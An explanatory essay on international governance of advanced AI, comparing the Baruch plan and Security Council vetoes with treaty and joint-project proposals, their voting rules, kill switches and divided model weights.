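The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. Its members were the 11 states then on the Security Council, plus Canada. That March, a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior US diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, published a design for an international authority that would own uranium mines and operate the dangerous plants itself. The group doubted that inspectors could police national plants, because much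 of the equipment serves both power stations and bombs. If the authority alone could own such equipment, the discovery of a national plant would be a clear warning.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal design but added swift punishment for states that broke the rules. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that the authority should own or manage every atomic activity that endangered world security, and license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator, though the veto would still apply to the council's other business.

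At the time, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, probably about nine. Under Baruch's plan, it would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. States would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would work on sharing scientific knowledge and on ways to enforce the ban. The Security Council's veto would stay as it was.

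On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so Baruch needed Soviet consent to remove that veto. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution endorsing the commission's work, and in August 1949 it tested its own atomic bomb. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952.

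### Why the plan failed

The commission's vote suggests why the veto clause alarmed the Soviet government. Ten of the 12 members sided with the United States, so a control authority with similar members could have condemned the Soviet Union whenever the Americans wanted.

The clause would also have gained the United States very little. Acheson objected that the only real punishment for a great power was war, which a Security Council veto could not prevent. There were other obstacles to an agreement as well. In December 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to inspectors' daily work, but the two sides still failed to agree.

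The two governments disagreed more deeply about the order of disarmament. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to make a bomb, while Soviet scientists would not yet have tested one.

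Each side's conduct gave the other reason for distrust. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was debating. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor five days before the commission voted.

Both governments could also tolerate the default outcome, an arms race, because the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union expected to catch up. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, parties that can tolerate the default concede little. Without the veto clause, the two governments would probably still have disagreed about who should disarm first.

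*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure. One researcher, Boudreaux, argues that rivals cannot be expected to find a proposal fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. The history supports this explanation better than the claim that a single clause ruined the plan.

### The Security Council's bargain

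When Baruch spoke, the veto was less than a year old. Under the UN Charter, a procedural motion in the Security Council now needs nine votes out of 15, from any members. Every other decision needs nine votes and no vote against from a permanent member. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The blocking minority is therefore one permanent member or any seven members, although the seven seldom unite. (As described earlier, aid to temporary members tends to rise when their votes matter.)

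A permanent member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. It may still vote on sanctions and the use of force, so it can veto any serious action against itself.

The UN's founders knowingly accepted the great-power veto. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had never included the United States and had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945. When smaller states, led by Australia, tried to narrow the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring, the great powers answered that there would be no UN without it. Tom Connally, a US senator and delegate, made the point by tearing up a copy of the draft charter in front of the other delegates.

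The reasoning behind the rule was similar to Acheson's. A council that outvoted a great power and then tried to enforce its decision might start the kind of war it existed to prevent. The veto gives great powers a reason to stay in the organisation, but it also lets them block action against themselves. In October 1956, Britain and France vetoed a call for states to refrain from using force in Egypt, and began bombing Egypt the next day. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its invasion of Ukraine.

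By the end of 2024, the Soviet Union and Russia had together cast more than 120 vetoes in the UN Security Council and the United States more than 80. Britain had cast about 30, China about 20 and France fewer than 20. Britain and France had not used the veto since 1989. The exact totals depend on whether one counts votes on amendments. These figures understate the veto's effect, because governments often drop a resolution they expect to be vetoed.

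Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each new veto, usually within ten working days. The debate can embarrass a government but cannot overturn its vote. Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter, and any permanent member can block an amendment.

### When a veto keeps sanctions in place

A veto protects the default outcome, so it can block new sanctions but can also prolong open-ended sanctions already in force. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council imposed sanctions with no end date. Lifting them required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. Most of the sanctions lasted until 2003.

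The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used the veto in the UN Security Council to make sanctions easier to restore. The council suspended its sanctions, but any state in the agreement could report a serious breach. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. Because any permanent member could veto that resolution, Russia and China gave up their power to shield Iran from the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, although Russia and China dispute that this was lawful.

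This procedure came close to Baruch's idea of punishment without a veto. It shows that permanent members will sometimes accept such a rule for another country, but none of the five has accepted one for itself.

### The UN debates of September 2026

*Silicon Sovereigns* (May 2025) argued that there was no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Global Digital Compact, UN members' 2024 agreement on digital policy, did not even mention an AI agency.

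By 21 September 2026, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed a joint statement initiated by Finland and Norway. They want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also called for mandatory testing of models before deployment.

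No permanent member of the Security Council signed the statement. Japan and India did not sign either, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding and sets no thresholds. It also does not provide for punishment, the subject on which a great power would most want a veto. An institution that only convened states could therefore be fairly easy to create, but it would have no way to stop a state that ignored its meetings.

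Two days later, the Security Council met to discuss AI. Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Yeni Safak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. He saw no reason to pause development and urged each country to make its own rules. At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said that no single nation or actor should dominate AI. Aguirre (2026) reports in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the company leaders who briefed the council, including Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, also asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

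The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. Senior officials of the two countries met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping, the US government announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. A dialogue between two governments fits Kratsios's position because neither can be outvoted, but it also cannot restrain either government against its will.

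### What each side would have to concede

A binding agreement would require both the United States and China to admit foreign inspectors to their data centres. The United States would also have to accept limits it had not set alone, and China would have to stop while it was behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. Either government could see a joint halt as unfair, since the United States could not extend its lead and China could not train the larger models needed to close the gap.

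The 20 countries would have to give up influence. The United States and China are unlikely to join a body in which some 190 other states can outvote them, so they may join only if they get a veto that the other members lack. Those members would still have to open their data centres to inspection.

But the 20 countries have some influence outside the UN. One of them, the Netherlands, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each country also controls its own market, and no permanent member can veto its national laws. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, wants every government to license AI companies and exclude those that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A company might abandon a small market rather than change its plans, though losing the whole EU would be much more expensive.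 Even then, the company could train the model elsewhere.

### A treaty with two vetoes

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that there had been few concrete proposals for an international halt, and offered one that borrowed from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, have since written a much more detailed draft. It would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ computing operations, slightly less than some well-known 2025 models used in training. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen of the AI chips common in 2025, which together cost about $500,000, could reach the lower limit in about a week.

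An executive council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. Any disagreement between the two would therefore leave the existing rule in place.

This default is cautious for the ban itself, because neither country can lift the ban or approve a medium-sized run alone. But the council must also agree before it can declare a violation or call for sanctions, so the United States and China can each veto their own punishment. Each can also veto a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely on their own intelligence services and to receive everything the technical body learns. That would help most at declared data centres, but a hidden one is harder to check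 without an inspection.

If monitoring reveals worrying behaviour, the technical body can pause a run until it considers the run safe. On a plain reading, the United States could veto the pause of an American run, but if it let the pause begin, China could later veto the decision to resume. A government that feared a long delay would therefore do better to veto the pause immediately, before anyone had investigated the danger. Drafters could remove this incentive by making a first pause of, say, 30 days immune from any veto and requiring both countries to agree to extend it.

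Deadlock could also weaken the ban over time. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. They would ban research into such methods, but suppose progress continued at the old rate. After $t$ years, a run at the fixed limit would be as powerful as one that used

$$10^{24} \times 3^{t}$$

operations with the original methods, or nine times the limit after two years. The head of the technical body could tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both council members approved it. Either country could therefore loosen the ban in practice by refusing to update it.

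Other states would have no vote. The two council members could amend the treaty and impose the change on them. They could also add members to the council, but each would bring another veto. If all five permanent members of the Security Council joined, and judged independently with the same skill as the earlier council of nine, the share of safe proposals approved would fall from 64% to 33%, and the share of dangerous ones from 9% to 0.2%. That might be a good trade for proposals to relax the ban, but a poor one for proposals to punish a violator, because refusing to punish is often the dangerous choice.

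### An agency without formal vetoes

Christoph (2024) tries to avoid vetoes in *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)*, a report written for the Future of Life Institute. He proposes a UN agency with an assembly of states, companies and civil society groups. Countries with advanced AI would have 100 votes each, plus more for their technological contributions. A middle tier would have 50 each, plus more for population, and the remaining countries 25 each. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two thirds of all votes, and no member or coalition could use more than 40%.

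The extra votes matter more than the basic ones. Suppose five of the UN's 193 members are in the top tier, 40 in the middle and 148 in the bottom. Without any extras, there are 6,400 votes, and the United States and China together have about 3% of them. If only those two receive extras, $x$ votes each, they can block a critical decision together when

$$\frac{200 + 2x}{6400 + 2x} > \frac{1}{3},$$

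which requires more than 1,450 extra votes each. The formula for extras would therefore decide whether the two leading AI powers have a joint veto or hardly any influence.

The 40% cap doesn't solve this, because any bloc with more than a third of the votes can block a critical decision. If every group that votes the same way counts as a coalition, the cap would also make a two-thirds majority impossible.

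Christoph's executive council, which would enforce the rules, is harder to interpret. In one passage it decides by "qualified majorities rather than vetoes", but in a later one it has a "usual consensus requirement". Company representatives would sit on the council, so if it needs consensus, a developer's representative could block a penalty against that developer. In a crisis, two thirds of the available members could act, but only with the approval of the chair and at least two deputy chairs, which gives the chair a veto over emergency action.

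The agency would rely on the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, to enforce its rules against a state. Christoph allows sanctions on serious violators to end after 24 months of full compliance under closer monitoring. Fixed conditions could prevent one hostile government from keeping sanctions in place forever, as could happen with Iraq. But someone would still have to certify compliance, and the passage doesn't specify who.

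| Question | Security Council | Scher and colleagues | Christoph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can block a sanction? | Any permanent member, or any seven members | The United States or China | Any council member if consensus applies; any permanent member of the Security Council if the agency needs its help against a state |
| Who can block permission to resume? | Any permanent member, if the sanctions have no end date | The United States or China | Whoever certifies 24 months of compliance |
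| What happens in a tie? | The motion fails | The motion fails, so existing limits stay | The motion fails wherever two thirds or consensus is needed |

Scher and colleagues' draft is clearer than Christoph's, and the two governments it depends on would probably accept it more readily. Christoph's draft would give other countries real influence, but its drafters would first have to settle how many votes the great powers get and whether the executive council must decide by consensus.

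### A veto by force

Scher and colleagues do not expect votes alone to restrain a great power. Their draft would let any member state use force, without a prior vote, when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The state could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time is short, and must publicly explain its aims and the conditions under which it would stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

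Some analysts think that powerful states already have this kind of veto without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a government making a bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, because they would see their own survival at stake. The prospect of sabotage might deter the government from trying. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

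The main objection is that rivals may not know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving ordinary customers. A rival might attack too late, after the developer has copied the weights elsewhere, or destroy a harmless project. The second error is another case of the unilateralist's curse, except that states block the project with bombs or computer viruses instead of votes. If each of five states has an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance that at least one attacks is about 41%.

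The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are also weaker than they look. They include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. A threat to bomb American or Chinese data centres is less believable, because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which Iran and Iraq could not do. Cyberattacks carry less risk of war, but a well-funded project might recover from one within months.

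A treaty could at least make mistaken attacks rarer, because a government with inspectors in every declared data centre has less reason to guess what its rivals are doing. But the draft provides for review only after an attack, by an executive council that decides by consensus. If the United States or China bombed a harmless data centre in a smaller country, that country would need its attacker's vote to have the strike declared unjustified.

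## An international AI project modelled on Intelsat

Unlike Scher and colleagues' treaty, a joint project to build advanced AI could begin without China, with the United States and a few allies. Its supporters cite Intelsat as a precedent. Intelsat was founded in 1964 and set up the first global system of communications satellites. The United States could have built that system alone but chose to share the ownership and some of the votes.

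*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why the US and European governments created Intelsat together. The US government wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, which would probably have served only rich countries. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they bargained for the best terms they could get.

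### Intelsat's voting rules

Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which depended at first on estimates of telephone traffic. The founding treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave 61% to Comsat, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose. Britain had 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and 15 other countries shared the rest. (Forethought gives the US figure as 60.1%, probably because two digits changed places. Newcomers could receive up to 17% of the votes, with every founder's share shrinking in proportion. That would have left 61% at about 50.6%, still a majority, but would have cut 60.1% to 49.9%.)

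Comsat could therefore decide ordinary matters alone. Fourteen important matters needed a combined vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than the largest member's share, which meant 73.5% at the start. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and Comsat's pay as manager of the system. The other countries had 39% between them, so none of these matters could pass without the United States.

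The 12.5-point requirement forced the United States to find some European support, because Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 points. For some decisions about satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Those three countries could then supply the points needed, so a united Europe could delay such a decision but not stop it.

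Permanent rules took effect in 1973 and ended the American veto. The voting article, *Article IX* (reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA), capped any governor's vote at 40% of the total and divided the excess equally among the others. A substantive decision then needed approval from either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could still block the first route but needed three other governors to block the second. On a board of 22, for example, 19 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

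### Dominance, deadlock and the end of Intelsat

The United States dominated the early years, though with its partners' consent and for a limited time. It got the geostationary satellites it preferred, which suited both developing countries and the US military. Deadlock was rare. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent.

According to Forethought, Intelsat's members took most early decisions unanimously. This is limited evidence of harmony, since members who know they would lose a vote have little reason to insist on one. Comsat had also ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the Intelsat agreement.

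The founders aimed to have permanent rules in force by 1 January 1970, but the rules did not take effect until February 1973. The interim rules continued in the meantime, so delay favoured the United States. It still gave up its majority, its veto and eventually Comsat's role as manager. It had promised a renegotiation to get good terms early, and it expected its technological lead to shrink.

Intelsat was an organisation of governments until 2001, when its members privatised it under pressure from competition. Domestic and regional satellite systems had taken some of its business, and fibre-optic cables had then taken much of its telephone traffic. The United States also had less reason to support it after the Cold War. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to hold the company to its public-service commitments. ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) lists securing a minimum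 level of funding among the questions its members still had to address.

Intelsat therefore shows that allies will accept a dominant partner for several years, and that the partner may later keep its promise to share power. But an AI project might give its dominant partner the means to ignore everyone else, which Intelsat's satellites never gave the United States.

### Why allies accept smaller votes

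Weighted voting is fairly unusual. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) cites data on 266 organisations in the decades after the Second World War. About 20% used weighted voting, about 45% decided by majority with equal votes, and 35% required unanimity. The overview is a self-described rough note that draws heavily on conversations with language models, so its details need checking, but the main comparisons are useful.

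| Organisation | Largest share of votes | Needed for some of the most important decisions | Can the largest member block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | United States, 61% | The United States plus 12.5 points | Yes |
| Intelsat, 1973 | United States, at most 40% | Two thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three | No |
| International Monetary Fund | United States, over 15% | 85% of votes | Yes |
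| ITER, a joint fusion reactor | Europe, 45.6% | Unanimity | Yes, as can every member |

Rich countries join bodies with weighted voting even when they get few votes. Britain has about 3% of the votes in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, and the Netherlands has about 1%. But powerful countries sometimes refuse to join without extra votes. The United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting.

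The overview also notes that members with small votes risk exploitation and that compliance tends to be lower than under unanimity. These drawbacks matter more for a project whose members promise not to train their own models than for a development bank, where an unhappy member can borrow less.

### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill adapts Intelsat's early rules to an organisation that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. The United States would found it with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies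 to do the work, and it would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen.

The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

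Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders, or six of nine. The United States could block any major decision by itself, because the other members could not reach two thirds of the votes without it. To pass one, it would need another 14.7% of the votes and the support of five other founders. Any four founders could also block a major decision.

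Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces this proposal and six related pieces, argues that most of the benefit of an international project should come from sharing control over a few decisions. It also argues that letting the United States run everything else makes the project faster, and easier for the US government to accept.

MacAskill's draft treaty lists these decisions as major:

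- which company develops the AI;
- limits on the model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave;
- when to deploy a model;
- when to release its weights;
- whether to give companies the intellectual property;
- whether to exclude a willing applicant;
- whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty;
- enforcement of the project's agreements.

A policy on how development should respond to growing risks would also need two thirds of the votes.

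### Shares that have no vote

The proposal leaves open how to count equity that carries no vote. Companies' shares would carry no votes, non-members' shares of the 10% for countries in good standing would probably carry none either, and all of the 23% would be unsold at first.

If all equity counts towards the total, the threshold is 66.7 points out of 100, and the founders start with only 67 between them. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision alone, so the rule amounts to unanimity until other countries buy shares.

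Now suppose only the votes that members actually have count. The United States starts with

$$\frac{52}{67} \approx 78\%,$$

which is more than two thirds. Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix leaves that requirement out. Under the treaty as drafted, the allies would have either a veto each or no power at all, depending on a definition that the treaty doesn't contain.

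This second method would also leave later investors' votes with no effect. Suppose the eight smaller founders have equal shares, 1.875 points each, and other countries buy the whole 23%. A major decision would need two thirds of the 90 voting points, which is 60. The United States and any five founders have 61.4, so they could pass it without the later investors, whose votes could never replace any of theirs. If China bought a fifth of the project, it could never change the result of a vote.

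### Measuring each founder's power

Because vote shares are such a poor guide here, it helps to count how often a member's support would decide the outcome. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in 1965, does this by considering every possible coalition. A member is critical to a coalition that wins with her and loses without her. If member $i$ is critical to $c_i$ coalitions, her index is

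$$\beta_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

Take a simplified project in which only the nine founders vote, the United States has 52 votes and the others have 1.875 each. A major decision needs two thirds of these 67 votes and six founders, so it passes if the United States and at least five others agree. The number of winning coalitions is

$$\binom{8}{5}+\binom{8}{6}+\binom{8}{7}+\binom{8}{8} = 93.$$

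The United States is critical to all 93 winning coalitions. Each of the eight allies is critical only when exactly four of the other seven have joined the United States, which happens in $\binom{7}{4} = 35$ coalitions. These counts sum to $93 + 8 \times 35 = 373$, so the United States has an index of 93/373 and each ally has 35/373.

| Decision | Who must agree | US index | Index of each ally |
|---|---|---|---|
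| Ordinary | The United States | 100% | 0% |
| Major, counting only founders' votes | The United States and any five allies | 24.9% | 9.4% |
| The same, without the six-founder rule | The United States | 100% | 0% |
| Major, counting all equity | All nine founders | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The rule in the second row is probably closest to what MacAskill intends. It would also work well if the founders judged like the members of the earlier council of nine. The United States deciding alone would then approve 30% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. Requiring five allies to agree as well would cut approval of dangerous models to 1.7%, but approval of safe models only to about 75%. Requiring unanimity, as in the last row, would cut approval of safe models to 13%.

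### Pressure on allies

The index treats every coalition as equally likely, and the error rates assume that founders judge independently. But the United States helps defend all eight allies, and most of them depend on American technology. If the four other Five Eyes countries always voted with the United States, it would need support from only one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The share of dangerous models approved would then rise from 1.7% to about 23%.

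Those four chip-producing countries could still block a major decision by voting together, but they would lose their veto if one of them defected. Security Council members that voted with the US received more US aid, which suggests that aid might persuade one of the four to defect.

MacAskill wants the allies to form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. The Europeans did this with Intelsat, but the United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to them, and Britain successfully argued that European countries should be free to vote separately. A coalition formed to negotiate an AI treaty could likewise split once voting began, unless its members also agreed in advance how to vote on matters such as the model's constitution.

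### The line between ordinary and major decisions

The list of major decisions includes releasing a model but not starting a training run. It also leaves out pausing development, although MacAskill values the project largely because it would give developers time to slow down. Unless the policy on growing risks dealt with pauses, the United States could refuse a pause that all eight allies wanted. "Deployment" might not cover a model that only the project's own researchers use, even if they use it to build its successor.

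Members would also need the project's approval for any training run of their own above $10^{27}$ computing operations, a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty. To get it, they would have to show that the model could not do much to automate AI research. A related note in the series argues for restricting only such dangerous abilities while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting, though its author is unsure whether this is technically possible. Approving these runs is not on the major list either, so unless it counts as enforcement, the United States could authorise an American run and refuse a British one.

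Someone must also decide which list a disputed question belongs to. In Intelsat after 1973, the board's chairman decided whether a question was procedural or substantive, and two thirds of the governors present and voting, each with one vote, could overrule him. MacAskill's draft has no equivalent rule. If the board settled such disputes by ordinary majority, the United States could classify almost any question as ordinary. Adopting Intelsat's rule would fix this easily, especially if the smaller founders chose the chair.

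Failure to agree also has different results for different items on the major list. A model stays undeployed unless the founders agree to deploy it, while a treaty violator goes unpunished unless they agree to enforce the treaty. The United States can block enforcement against itself.

### Kill switches and divided weights

MacAskill adds physical checks because a country could ignore a vote. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches, and the project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders.

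He suggests dividing the weights with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which is simplest to see with two people. Draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at a secret number, and give each person a different point on the line. One point fits lines through every possible secret, so it reveals nothing, while two points fix the line. For a threshold of six founders, the line becomes a curve,

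$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5,$$

where $s$ is the secret and the other coefficients are random. Each founder gets one point other than the one at $x = 0$. Any six points determine the curve and therefore $s$, but five reveal nothing. (Real systems do this with remainders after division by a large prime number.) Since model weights are enormous files, the project would probably encrypt them normally and divide only the key.

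The United States would need five allies to decrypt the weights, but six allies could decrypt them without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. The United States would probably object to that, and a drafter could rule it out by also requiring an American key. A more serious weakness is that a data centre needs decrypted weights to run or train a model, and whoever controlled the building at that moment might copy them. Dividing the key therefore protects stored weights much better than weights in use.

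MacAskill's proposal seems to let any one founding member shut the project down alone. He says only that the leaders of all the founding members would have access to the kill switches, and he sets a threshold of two thirds for decrypting the weights but none for using a switch. The draft treaty doesn't mention the switches.

That reading would let New Zealand stop a training run that the other eight founders supported. If each of the nine had an independent 10% chance of a mistaken or self-interested shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 61%. Requiring three founders to act together would lower it to about 5%. If the United States seized the project, and each of the eight allies had a 70% chance of responding, at least three would respond 99% of the time. A threshold of three looks much better than one, provided the allies can coordinate quickly.

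Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the proposal, concedes that the United States might not accept shared switches. It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns part of the hardware and can destroy only that part. One founder could then act alone without stopping the whole project. But if each founder owned the hardware on its own territory, the American half would keep running even after every ally had destroyed its chips.

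### If the United States leaves or takes over

A country could leave Intelsat on three months' notice if it paid what it owed, but MacAskill's draft has no rules on withdrawal. The United States would have the most to gain from leaving just after the project built AGI, when it would no longer need to share the results. It would have half the computing power on its territory and probably most of the engineers, since the companies MacAskill suggests hiring are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

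The allies could respond by withholding new chips and the machines that make them. This would hurt a project that still needed to grow, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working. The US government could also send troops or police to disconnect the switches there, and a switch is useful only if it works when the host state tries to disable it. Bostrom's system, which requires regular signals from abroad, would be harder to defeat because cutting the connection would cause a shutdown.

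The project's rules would be temporary, like Intelsat's first ones. The founders would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might become so powerful that it governed the world in practice, and that people would design a better government later, with AI's help. It also recommends fixed voting shares until then. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones.

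Fixed shares would preserve the American majority if talks on permanent rules failed. Intelsat's interim rules stayed in force until permanent ones replaced them, and MacAskill's draft doesn't specify what would happen after his deadline. If the old rules continued, the United States could keep its 52% by rejecting every alternative. It accepted less control in Intelsat because it expected other countries to catch up. After AGI, its lead might grow instead, and Forethought's history of Intelsat acknowledges that this could make the United States less willing to give up control. Drafters could set a default less favorable to the United States, such as equal votes for the founders once the deadline passed, but this would constrain it only if it still needed its partners.

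### China outside the founding group

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would refuse to admit it. He would invite China to buy shares later, and he leaves out Taiwan partly to make that easier. He also prefers a coalition of democracies. *AGI and World Government* cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the project, but that is still high.

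If China stayed out of the project but stopped training frontier models, it would receive limited access to the project's AI, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty, and some equity. The equity would come from the 10% of the project reserved for countries in good standing, with half divided equally between countries and half by population. If every country qualified, China's share would be just under 0.9% of the project. In return, China would leave frontier development to a group led by its main rival.

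The promise about sovereignty would also be hard to believe. Enforcing it would be a major decision, which the United States or any four founders could block. China would have no vote unless it bought shares.

The Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small because Soviet technology lagged and most of the country's long-distance calls were domestic. That offers little reassurance about China, which has much more reason to compete in AI and is much closer to catching up. MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict, but argues that a UN-led project that included China would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council. Another note in the series suggests a way to involve more countries. When AI reached certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other nations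 to draft treaties.

### Why the United States might agree

The United States would share the cost, which MacAskill thinks could reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. It would also secure its supply of chips and attract foreign researchers who might not want to help one country dominate the world. In return, it would give up sole control over only a short list of decisions.

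Allies could also retaliate if the United States refused. They could withhold chipmaking equipment or sell it to China, close their markets to American AI, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or build a rival, as Europe did with the aircraft maker Airbus. The threat to withhold equipment is the most credible, given ASML's monopoly. But the leading chip manufacturer, TSMC, is in Taiwan, which would not be a founder. In the extreme case, MacAskill imagines cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they think superintelligence is close.

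He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as important but comparable to electricity or the internet. The main attraction of a joint project would then be sharing costs, and such a project would be less likely than if they expected AI to improve itself very rapidly. The White House's rejection of "globalist" control in September 2026 did not rule out a project with an American majority. But a government that objects to foreign rules will probably object even more to giving foreign leaders access to a switch in an American data centre.

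MacAskill supports the project only tentatively. He worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and the concentration of power, and he regrets that the founders would represent so few of the world's people. Paying for larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, which he would accept in exchange for more control over how it develops. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, because he now thinks that AI may speed up its own research only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives may lead companies to make AI systems do what people intend. He doesn't plan to continue this research, but thinks a detailed design could be useful if political opinion changed suddenly and governments had to agree on one quickly.

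## Chips that obey only jointly approved rules

MacAskill's joint project would protect shared control with kill switches and divided weights. A proposal called flexHEG would instead build shared control into AI chips, so that a chip would block any computation that breaks the agreed rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea and is the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research.

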